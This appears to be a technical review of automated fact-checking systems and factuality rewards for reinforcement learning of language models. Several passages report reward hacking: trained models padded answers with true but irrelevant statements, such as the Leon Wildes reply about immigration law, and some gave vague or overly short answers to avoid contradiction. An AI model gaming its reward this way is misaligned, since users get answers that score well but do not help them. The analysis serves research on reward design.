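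VeriScore's verdicts are also less accurate on unsupported claims, where accuracy matters most. GPT-4o, the best of the four language models that Song and colleagues tested, reached an F1 of 0.84 on supported claims and 0.73 on unsupported ones.

SAFE did poorly when judged by human preferences and by human labels. Three annotators compared its lists of claims with VeriScore's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements, although the test left out SAFE's relevance check to save money. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both systems' verdicts on 5,020 sentences with labels derived from human annotations. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported sentences and the accuracy on the rest, for which guessing gives 50%. With GPT-4o-mini, SAFE scored 53% to 59% across the five groups of sentences, and VeriScore scored 68% to 70%. However, VeriScore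 gave no verdict on 8% to 23% of the sentences, while SAFE skipped fewer than 2%.

### Errors in splitting

A splitter can divide a sentence too finely. From a sentence about a museum in Napoleon's former home, SAFE extracted four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Such trivial claims are always true, so they raise precision without making the answer more informative. If the sentence is wrong, overlapping claims can make one mistake count several times.

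Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can also destroy its meaning. Suppose an account says Curie's second Nobel Prize secured her reputation as a leading scientist. A checker could confirm the prize and the reputation separately without learning whether the prize secured the reputation. Song and colleagues therefore keep such sentences whole, but long claims are harder to match with a search result and more often end up without support.

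Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, measured how much the splitter affects verification. They gave the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model either FactScore's or VeriScore's splitting instructions and used the same verifier throughout. FactScore's instructions produced 23 claims on average and an F1 score, averaged over the two verdicts, of 65.5%. VeriScore's produced 8 claims on average and a score of 69.8%. They then trained the splitter with GRPO, rewarding its claims for leading the verifier to the correct verdict and for meeting a checklist of quality criteria. This raised the score to 71.8%, still with about eight claims.

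The amount of detail in each claim also affects the score. VeriScore treats "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910" as one claim, so the wrong year makes all of it unsupported. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates the core statement, that Curie won the prize, from qualifiers such as the year. Each part counts as one unit, so this sentence gets half credit.

On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores correlated with human scores at 0.89 to 0.91, depending on the model that ran it, and VeriScore's at 0.88 to 0.89. TriQua's score for a biography was off by about 8 percentage points on average and VeriScore's by about 9, so partial credit is a small improvement. An error of 8 points could easily reverse the order of two similar accounts of Curie's life, though some of the error would affect both accounts equally and cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

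### Missing evidence and wrong verdicts

Min and colleagues examined 30 statements that the ChatGPT version of FactScore had judged wrongly. Retrieval was a bigger problem than reasoning. In 70% of cases, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. In 17%, other passages distracted the model from the relevant one, and in 7% the statement made no sense without its context. Only one of the 30 errors occurred when the model had the right passage and nothing to distract it.

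"Unsupported" can also mean that the search didn't find enough evidence to judge a claim. When annotators compared 320 claims with search results for VeriScore, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 3%. The other 42% were inconclusive. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so about 94% of its unsupported claims would be inconclusive. Song and colleagues investigated 15 inconclusive claims further. Two were too vague to check, and the full text of a web page confirmed one. For the other twelve, more searching found only a weak contradiction of one claim.

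Some claims that Wikipedia doesn't support are still true. Min and colleagues took 30 such claims about little-known people, searched the whole web, and found support for three. A reward that checks claims only against Wikipedia penalises a true but obscure detail about Marie Curie's years as a governess as heavily as an invented prize. Training can therefore push the policy to keep to well-documented facts.

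Retrieving more text does not solve this problem. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a checker that read the top ten search results caught only 16% of unsupported sentences, and with twenty results it caught 11%. When it instead turned the unresolved part of a sentence into a new claim and searched again, it caught 52%. It also wrongly rejected 11% of supported sentences, up from 5%, but balanced accuracy rose from 55% to 70%.

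A language model may rely on its own assumptions even when it has useful passages to check a claim against. In an example from Min and colleagues, their smaller Llama model accepted the false statement that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although a Wikipedia passage described him as Canadian. Most of ChatGPT's errors also came from accepting unsupported statements. During training, such errors would reward a policy for inventing plausible claims.

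### Newer checkers and their costs

The average answer in *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) has 14 sentences and 23 checkable claims. To check it, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, runs 23 searches, and makes 23 more model calls to judge the claims. This takes about 100 seconds.

VeriFastScore first searches for evidence, using each sentence of the answer as a query. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then reads the whole answer with all the search results and lists the claims and verdicts in one pass. This is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. The researchers trained the model on VeriScore's output, and its scores for individual answers correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80. However, the model reproduces only 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gives a different verdict on 18% and misses 15%. Some of these differences may be corrections,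 since the comparison is with VeriScore instead of human labels, but the model probably also learned VeriScore's mistakes.

FaStFact, another checker from 2025, saves time by relying more on the language model's internal knowledge and searching only when necessary. ElementCheck, from August 2026, saves effort on simple sentences. It maps the links between the people, places, dates and other items in a sentence. If every pair of items is connected by a path of at most three links, it checks the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it checks each link separately and runs a new search for those it cannot resolve.

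Wang and colleagues compared the costs and accuracy of these systems using GPT-4o-mini. The costs in the next table are for the set with human labels only, and the other columns are averages over that set and two sets of scientific texts.

| Checker | Model calls per answer | Searches per answer | Sentences judged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 125 | 94 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 45 | 34 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
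| FaStFact | 23 | 5 | 44.1% | 59.1% |
| ElementCheck | 26 | 21 | 80.9% | 64.8% |

VeriFastScore, which uses its own model, judged 87.9% of sentences with a balanced accuracy of 58.4%. ElementCheck needs far fewer calls than VeriScore and covers more sentences, but it is hardly more accurate on the sentences it judges. On 2,468 sentences that VeriScore, FaStFact and ElementCheck all judged, VeriScore was slightly better than ElementCheck at telling supported sentences from the rest (74.4% against 73.8%). ElementCheck was better at telling contradicted sentences from those without enough evidence, which could help a developer who wants to penalise only contradictions.

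Results also depend on the language model. With the open model Qwen3-235B, ElementCheck judged 93.6% of sentences with a balanced accuracy of 70.4%, the best average in the study. FaStFact's coverage ranged from 44% to 86% depending on the model. Overall, costs have fallen faster than error rates since 2024, and even the best of these checkers misjudges many sentences.

Splitting claims into smaller parts may not always be worthwhile. Liu and colleagues tested language models on short claims that came with the relevant evidence. Qwen3.5-397B reached an F1 of 86.2% when it judged each claim whole, 85.9% with TriQua's splitting and 83.6% with VeriScore's. With a smaller model, judging whole claims led by more than four points. Splitting gives a strict checker more chances to reject a true claim, because rejecting any part means rejecting the whole claim. These results may not hold for long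 answers, where the checker must also find the evidence and smaller claims may make better search queries.

### Running the check at every training step

Chen and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, made VeriScore fast enough for online training without simplifying it. The original program mostly works through an answer one step at a time and took about two minutes per answer on their hardware. Their version splits all the sentences into claims at once, runs the searches simultaneously and judges all the claims in parallel, which cut the average time to less than five seconds.

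Checking the roughly 16,000 answers in the training run one after another would take about 22 days at two minutes each, or 22 hours at five seconds each. The faster version does just as much work, so the speed comes from hardware. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B split the answers into claims and judged them on 32 high-end graphics processors, while the training itself used 40.

The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first learned from examples to write out its reasoning and then a separate answer. During GRPO it wrote four responses to each prompt. The checker read only the answers, so claims in the reasoning did not affect the score directly.

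### A reward with three parts

A response in the wrong format receives −1. The reward for any other response is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · ln(1 + F) + μ · B

As before, T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number of those claims with support. B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The first term measures precision, the second measures detail, and the third measures relevance and general quality. λ and μ weight the second and third terms.

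Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero when an answer has no claims, but it also penalizes very short answers. An answer with one supported claim out of one scores 0.50 on the first term, while ten out of ten scores 0.91. The penalty shrinks quickly as the number of claims grows, and an answer with 45 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.88, slightly less than ten out of ten. The detail term can reverse that order. With λ at 0.01, the shorter answer still scores higher (0.93 versus 0.92), but with λ at 0.1, the longer one does (1.27 versus 1.15).

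The first term can reward extra detail by itself. Suppose the policy adds a claim that the checker will support with probability p. The expected value of the term changes from F/(T + 1) to (F + p)/(T + 2), which is an increase if

p > F/(T + 1)

The policy therefore gains by adding any claim whose chance of support is higher than the answer's current score. Many claims would meet this threshold at first, because the starting model's precision was only 45%, but the threshold rises as the answers become more accurate. When 45 of an answer's 50 claims are supported, a new claim needs an 88% chance of support. The detail term encourages the policy to include less certain claims by lowering this threshold to 87% when λ is 0.01 and 79% when λ is 0.1.

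This calculation does not depend on whether the claim answers the question. A truism about radioactivity will almost certainly be supported, so adding one to an account of Curie's life is safer than adding a specific fact about her. Only the third term discourages adding such truisms.

### What happened when the parts changed

Chen and colleagues trained five models, each with a different version of the reward. The next table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o picked the trained model's answer over the starting model's.

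| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
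| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised the share of supported claims by almost 25 percentage points. It also increased the number of supported claims, so this run did not produce the very short answers the researchers had warned about. But GPT-4o rated the answers lower than the starting model's, and the researchers suspect that some of the added facts had little to do with the question.

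Adding the detail term gave the best precision in the table and eight more supported claims per answer, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Anyone judging by factuality alone would have chosen this model. When the researchers read its answers, they found that true but less relevant general statements had inflated both precision and the count of supported claims.

An early experiment produced a more obvious case of the same behaviour. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead offered a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on precision and detail, though it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

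Replacing the detail term with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%. Compared with rewarding precision alone, it lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one per answer. The researchers present this version as their main model, so their main result comes from a reward with λ set to zero. Its answers also contain about three more supported claims than the DPO baseline's.

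The model trained with all three terms and λ at 0.01 made 13% more supported claims than the main model, with slightly lower precision and a win rate just above 50%. Raising λ to 0.1 added many more supported claims but also more unsupported ones, and the win rate fell below 50% again.

Two invented answers show how the weights could produce this pattern. The first describes Curie's life, and 18 of its 20 claims are supported. The second contains little about Curie and a lot about radioactivity, and 38 of its 40 claims are supported. Suppose the judge prefers the first answer, but not the second, to the starting model's answer.

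| λ | μ | Account of Curie's life | Facts about radioactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.927 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.887 | 0.963 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.957 | 0.927 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.963 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.252 | 1.293 |

The relevant account wins only in the third and fourth rows, the two versions with win rates above 50%. In the last row, twenty extra supported claims outweigh the relevance bonus.

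The bonus is also coarse, since it gives the same 0.1 to an answer slightly better than the starting model's and to one far better. If all four answers to a prompt win the comparison, or all four lose, the bonus has no effect on their advantages. It can prevent the policy from becoming less helpful than the starting model, but it offers little incentive to become much more helpful.

### Limits of the evidence

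Nobody checked the trained model's claims by hand. Chen and colleagues give cost as the reason, although checking a sample of 200 answers at $4 each would have cost only about $800.

The researchers also acknowledge that training against VeriScore may have taught the policy to write what that checker scores highly. To reduce this risk, they used different models for training and testing. During training, Llama-3.3-70B extracted and judged the claims, and the small starting model compared answers for the relevance bonus. For the final tests, they used the original VeriScore, with its own smaller models, and GPT-4o as the judge of quality. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come only from exploiting the quirks of one language model.

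However, both versions of VeriScore use extracts from Google Search and treat a claim without evidence as unsupported. If the policy replaced true but obscure details with well-documented ones, its precision would rise in training and testing even if it made just as many false statements. The 23-point gain shows that search results support a much larger share of the model's claims than before. Human checkers would have to establish how much of the gain reflects fewer false statements.

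## One pass-or-fail verdict on the whole answer

A claim-by-claim reward gives partial credit, which a policy can collect with true but irrelevant statements. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues replace partial credit with a single verdict. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a verifier finds nothing in the answer that contradicts the evidence, and 0 otherwise. The passage that dates Curie's chemistry prize to 1910 scores 0, although three of its four claims are true.

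### How the check works

The researchers collected the evidence before training. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those whose replies contained checkable facts. For each prompt, they used the stored reply as a Google query and saved up to ten web pages. They dropped any prompt with fewer than three pages.

During training, a keyword-matching program called BM25 picks the eight saved passages closest to the answer. Each passage is 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The language model Qwen3-32B then reads the prompt, answer and passages in one pass and outputs a brief reason and a score. Because this method doesn't split answers into claims, it runs two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward.

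The instructions tell the verifier to give a score of 1 even if the passages do not support everything in the answer, as long as they do not contradict it. An invented anecdote about Curie's years as a governess therefore passes unless a saved page contradicts it. The pages are also most likely to cover topics mentioned in the stored reply, so the check is weaker for an answer that covers other topics.

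A stricter rule that required support for every claim would have been hard to use. Annotators checking claims for VeriScore found 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. If those rates applied independently to each claim, an answer with 23 claims would avoid contradiction about half the time, but only one such answer in a million would have support for every claim. A group in which every answer fails gives GRPO no training signal. With eight answers per prompt, as in this study, 99% of groups would contain both passes and failures at a 50% pass rate, but only 34% would at a 5% pass rate.

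### Why equal rewards can preserve style

For a single prompt, the training objective is the sum over all answers of π(y)·r(y) − β·π(y)·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short solution, which adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative to zero:

r(y) − β · [ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

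Since β and λ are the same for every answer, the best policy π* gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), the formula on which DPO also relies. For any two answers A and B, it follows that

π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If both answers pass, their rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If a model wrote warm accounts of Curie's life three times as often as dry ones, and both kinds passed equally often, it would still favor warm accounts three to one after training. Under a graded score, any difference in reward changes the ratio. With β at 0.003, a difference of one percentage point in precision multiplies the ratio by 28.

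Suppose a model writes only the three accounts below. The table shows how often it would write each one at the optimum.

| Account | Before training | Pass-or-fail, β = 0.1 or 0.01 | Precision, β = 0.1 | Precision, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, 18 of 20 claims supported, none contradicted | 30% | 75% | 26% | 0% |
| One sentence, fully supported | 10% | 25% | 23% | 100% |
| Detailed, 18 of 20 claims supported, wrong birth year | 60% | 0% | 51% | 0% |

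The pass-or-fail reward removes the account with the wrong birth year and keeps the other two in a three-to-one ratio. Precision gives the two detailed accounts the same score and, when the penalty is weak, leaves almost only the single sentence.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as the weight β on the KL penalty shrinks, the optimal policy under a binary reward approaches the starting model with its failing answers removed. Sampling from the starting model until an answer passes would give the same distribution. Without the KL penalty, this varied policy and one that always repeats a single passing answer are equally optimal.

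Removing failures still shifts the mix toward short answers, because long answers have more chances to fail. If 3% of claims are contradicted, 74% of answers with ten claims pass, but only 30% of those with forty do. A model that wrote both lengths equally often would end up writing ten-claim answers 71% of the time.

Real models also cannot reach the optimum exactly, and Dymetman warns that a small β then favours narrow policies. In a toy example with three valid outputs, one policy gives a valid output 98% of the time but produces the same one 88% of the time. Another nearly matches the ideal mix but gives a valid output only 93% of the time. Once β is small enough, the first policy scores higher on the objective.

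### What keeps the model answering

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always earns a reward of 1. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, so answering never has a higher expected reward than abstaining, however confident the model is. Under the ternary reward for short answers, by contrast, answering has the higher expected reward when the model is more than 50% confident.

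Only the KL penalty pulls the other way. Suppose training can change how often the model answers a question but not which answers it gives. If q₀ is the probability of answering before training and q the best probability afterwards, then

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) · exp(−(1 − p)/β)

With β at 0.1, a model that starts out answering 99% of the time would still answer 97% of the time when it is 90% likely to be right, and 40% when it is 50% likely to be right. But Chen, Asai and colleagues used values of 0.001 and 0.003, at which the formula predicts that the model would almost never answer even when it is 90% likely to be right.

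Their models did keep answering, which suggests that training ended far from the optimum. Training typically ran for 2,000 steps, and the researchers stopped it early if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. The starting models also rarely abstained, and GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes.

### Results on long and short answers

The table below compares Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward with three alternatives. For long answers, the hallucination rate also counts unsupported claims that the reward does not penalize. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a fixed reference model, adjusted for length. The last column averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming.

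| Model and training | Hallucination rate, long | Hallucination rate, short | AlpacaEval | Ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning on its most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
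| VeriScore reward | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

The two rewards differ by only three points on the larger model's long answers. Binary RAR's advantage is much clearer on short questions and in general quality.

The model's biographies also became shorter. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5 per biography, even though the reward penalizes only contradictions. This is probably because the model cannot predict which of its doubtful claims a document will contradict, so it learns to drop doubtful claims in general. If it had learned to invent uncheckable details instead, the number of unsupported claims would have risen.

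The researchers took short questions from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. They told the model to reply "I don't know" when it was unsure. The breakdown below follows from their error rates, abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions.

| Qwen3-8B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
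| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

The abstract gives the drops in wrong answers as 44.4% and 21.7%, but these are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

The new abstentions fell mostly on questions the model would have got wrong. Abstaining at random would have lost about 10 points of correct answers on PopQA, but the model lost only 2.4. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was slightly higher than before training on both tests, so the model had not forgotten the facts. It still guesses often. On PopQA, it is right on only 40% of the questions it attempts, below the 50% at which answering breaks even under the ternary reward.

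### Which parts of the design matter

Chen, Asai and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. With β at 0.001, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything, and its AlpacaEval score fell. With β at 0.003, its answers stayed detailed. But their main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001, so the safe value probably depends on the model. The experiment shows that models can cheat this reward by giving vaguer or shorter answers if the penalty is too weak, although the researchers write in their lay summary of the ICML conference version that models can't.

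Three other rewards each changed part of the design, and all three gave worse results:

| Reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 if VeriScore is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | The reward remained sensitive to style, and general quality fell |
| Share of claims that no document contradicts | The policy wrote correct but less relevant statements |
| Rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier | The policy exploited the verifier's taste for certain styles |

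The first of these is also a binary reward, so by the derivation above it should preserve the relative probabilities of passing answers too. Its failure suggests that the criterion for passing matters as much as having only two scores. An answer with support for a third of its claims can reach the 0.5 threshold by adding truisms. Under Binary RAR, an answer with a wrong date fails no matter how many truisms it adds.

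### The dispute over graded rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the VeriScore reward lowered Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2, and they conclude that graded factuality rewards damage general quality. But in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with a VeriScore-based reward and report a win rate of 54.4%.

The 42.2 and 54.4% figures are on different scales. AlpacaEval compares the model with a fixed reference, and the model's score fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The 54.4% comes from direct comparisons with the starting model, where 50% means no change.

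The rewards also differed. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reached 54.4% with a reward that included a relevance term, and their win rate fell below 50% without it. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe how their baseline extracts and checks claims, but they mention no relevance term. Both studies therefore found that rewarding supported claims alone makes answers worse. Neither compared Binary RAR with a graded reward that includes relevance.

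The training runs also differed in length. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, because the model's general abilities were declining. More steps might have reduced hallucinations further, but quality would probably have fallen further too.

Amatya and colleagues reran the graded reward with and without the relevance term and saw the same behaviour. This is weak evidence about the term's effect, because they used a tenth of the original training steps and the reward never rose.

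A stricter pass-or-fail rule did considerable harm in another study, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The rule gave an answer a score of 1 only if no sentence in it was contradicted or unsupported. The study also measured coverage, which is how many of the points on a prompt-specific checklist an answer includes.

| Model and training | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
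|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Strict pass-or-fail | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| With detail and relevance terms | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 | 4.6% |
| Strict pass-or-fail | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 | 1.6% |
| With detail and relevance terms | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 | 2.4% |

Under the strict rule, both models wrote more fully supported answers but covered less of what the prompts called for, and their creative writing got worse. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few steps. Adding detail and relevance terms restored most of the lost quality for Qwen but little for DeepSeek. Making a reward binary therefore does not by itself make it safe. Binary RAR's leniency toward unsupported statements may help keep its answers informative, even though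 it looks like a flaw.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards long answers with a binary score for factual correctness and, as another safeguard, subtracts penalties for format and information density. The training has no KL penalty, so the objective doesn't tie the policy to the starting model's style.

### Calibration-aware generation

*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, compares both rewards with a method that judges the steps of a model's reasoning instead of the finished answer. The model first reasons through a question in writing and then answers it. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and a step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold. Thresholds of around 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer using only facts from reliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers,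 this raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%.

The model learns by imitation, without any reward, from examples that contain the question, the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. It then labels its own reasoning and leaves anything it marked as unreliable out of the answer. While reasoning about Curie, for instance, it could consider a date for her second prize, mark the date as unreliable and mention only the prize. Smaller models go through a second stage of training, distillation, in which a larger model trained the same way guides the smaller one word by word on text the smaller one has written.

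The next table gives the average VeriScore over five sets of prompts. VeriScore combines precision and recall. The graded reward in this comparison did include the detail and relevance terms.

| Model | Before | Graded reward | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
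| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 64.4 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | – |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither is consistently ahead. This comparison is the closest to a fair test of the dispute, but it covers only factuality and the amount of supported detail, not which reward better preserves general quality.

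The comparison also suggests that Binary RAR's gains may not transfer easily. It lowered Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had used it to reduce the same model's hallucination rate on biographies from 76.2% to 45.8%. The two studies used different graders and evidence, but those differences alone seem unlikely to turn a 30-point gain into a small loss. The later study may have trained its baselines less effectively.

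Calibration-aware generation also loses some detail. Before distillation, it raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 60.2% to 70.8% but lowered its recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. After distillation, recall was 76.8% and precision was 69.7%. Changing some of the model's labels from reliable to unreliable made its answers shorter, and the reverse change made them longer, so the labels do affect what the model includes.

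The lead over both rewards may be somewhat inflated. VeriScore supplied the training labels and also graded the results, and GPT-5 rewrote the training answers and ran the final VeriScore checks.

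## Rewards drawn from the model's own knowledge

Calibration-aware generation relies on a model's ability to judge which of its own statements are reliable, and that ability can also supply a reward. If a model carries information about whether a statement is true, reading that information during training takes far fewer resources than searching the web for every claim. FactTune-MC, a simple version of this idea, scored claims by how consistently a model repeated them.

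Some evidence for the idea comes from wrong answers. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked eight small open models questions such as where a person was born. In a substantial fraction of the failures, they could decode the start of the correct answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, although a different word scored highest at the last step. They avoid calling this knowledge because different decoding methods give different results about which facts a model has available. When they forced the model to begin with the correct first word, most of the full answers were still wrong.

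Prasad and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might not use such information. The model may have no clear sign that the prompt calls for facts rather than fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded confident answers whether or not they were true. The internal check may happen at a point in the network that has little influence on the output.

### A checklist of what the model can already state

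In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced KLCF, which trains a model to state more of the facts it can already get right and fewer of those it gets wrong.

Before training, the starting model answers each prompt eight times with high randomness, and a second model splits the answers into claims. A large verifier, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then compares each claim with ten passages from a copy of Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or undecided. Only this step needs external evidence, and it happens once.

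The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become the prompt's checklist. For the 14-billion-parameter model in the main experiments, the average prompt had 38 supported claims and a checklist of 11. A checklist for Curie's life might include her birthplace, her two Nobel Prizes and the discovery of radium. But the checklist omits any fact that appears in none of the eight answers, however important it is.

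The same labels train a truthfulness reward model, which scores any claim from 0 to 1 without consulting documents. It is initialized from the same pretrained model as the policy. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, it classified 83.5% correctly. The pretrained model reached 81.0% with only a few examples in its prompt, so most of the information was in that model before it was trained on the labels.

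During training, a checker compares each answer with the checklist. If the answer states C items correctly, contradicts X and omits M, and S is the average truthfulness score of all its claims, the factual part of the reward is

R = κ · C/(C + X + M) + γ · C/(C + X) + μ · S

The first term measures coverage, the second accuracy on the checklist, and the third truthfulness beyond it. The weights add up to 1, and the main runs used ¼, ¼ and ½. The full reward also includes a small bonus from a preference reward model for general quality, and penalties for incorrect formatting and for answers longer than 850 tokens.

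Suppose the checklist for Curie has ten items. One account gets six right and one wrong, and its claims average 0.90 for truthfulness. The single sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" gets one item right and scores 0.99 for truthfulness. With the main weights, the account receives a reward of 0.81 and the sentence 0.77. If truthfulness were the whole reward, the sentence would score higher.

Li and colleagues' experiments with different weights show the same conflict. In the next table, LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Recall uses VeriScore's formula, with 32 claims expected of a complete answer. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on Factory, a set of difficult prompts.

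| Weights (κ, γ, μ) | Precision, biographies | Precision, LongWiki | Recall, LongWiki | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 81.5% |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 65.5% |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 69.5% | 67.9% | 43.4% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 15.3% |

The checklist alone barely improves precision, and truthfulness alone produces accurate answers that omit a lot and usually lose the comparison. The main weights improve precision without reducing recall. Training the same model with FactScore as the reward gives lower precision on biographies (54.8%) and reduces LongWiki recall to 53.2%.

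A reward based on self-knowledge can shorten answers if it doesn't also reward coverage. The FAITH method's reward depends on whether the model seems to know the answer to a short question. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with FAITH, its answers to long-form prompts shrank to one word, partly because the training examples also had short answers.

The gains in the table look large partly because the starting model had no training in following instructions. Its chat version, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scores 61.1% on biographies without KLCF, about the same as the main run. When Li and colleagues applied KLCF to the chat version, precision rose by only 1 to 4 points on four benchmarks. Recall rose much more, for example from 41% to 69% on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. For a model that is already usable, KLCF therefore mainly adds detail and improves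 precision slightly. The precision gain is uncertain because the same verifier labelled the training claims and judged the claims in all four tests.

KLCF is much faster than searching during training. A training step took 212 seconds with KLCF, compared with 1,141 seconds when FactScore supplied the reward. Over 100 steps, KLCF saves 26 hours, or about six after subtracting the roughly 20 hours of preparation. Later runs can reuse the checklists and reward model.

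### Probes that find errors and grade repairs

KLCF's truthfulness model is a full-sized language model that reads claims as text. Prasad and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), instead uses probes, which read a model's activations. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also turns such signals into a reward, and reports that other researchers had used them to detect hallucinations in finished text or to steer a model as it writes.

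The probes learn from an expensive grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT wrote about 77,000 long answers, and Gemini picked out about 5 million checkable spans, such as names, dates and numbers. It labelled 65% of them supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided. A localization probe learned to find such spans in new text, and a classification probe learned to estimate whether each one is false. In validation, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94, which means it would score a random false span above a random true one 94% of the time.

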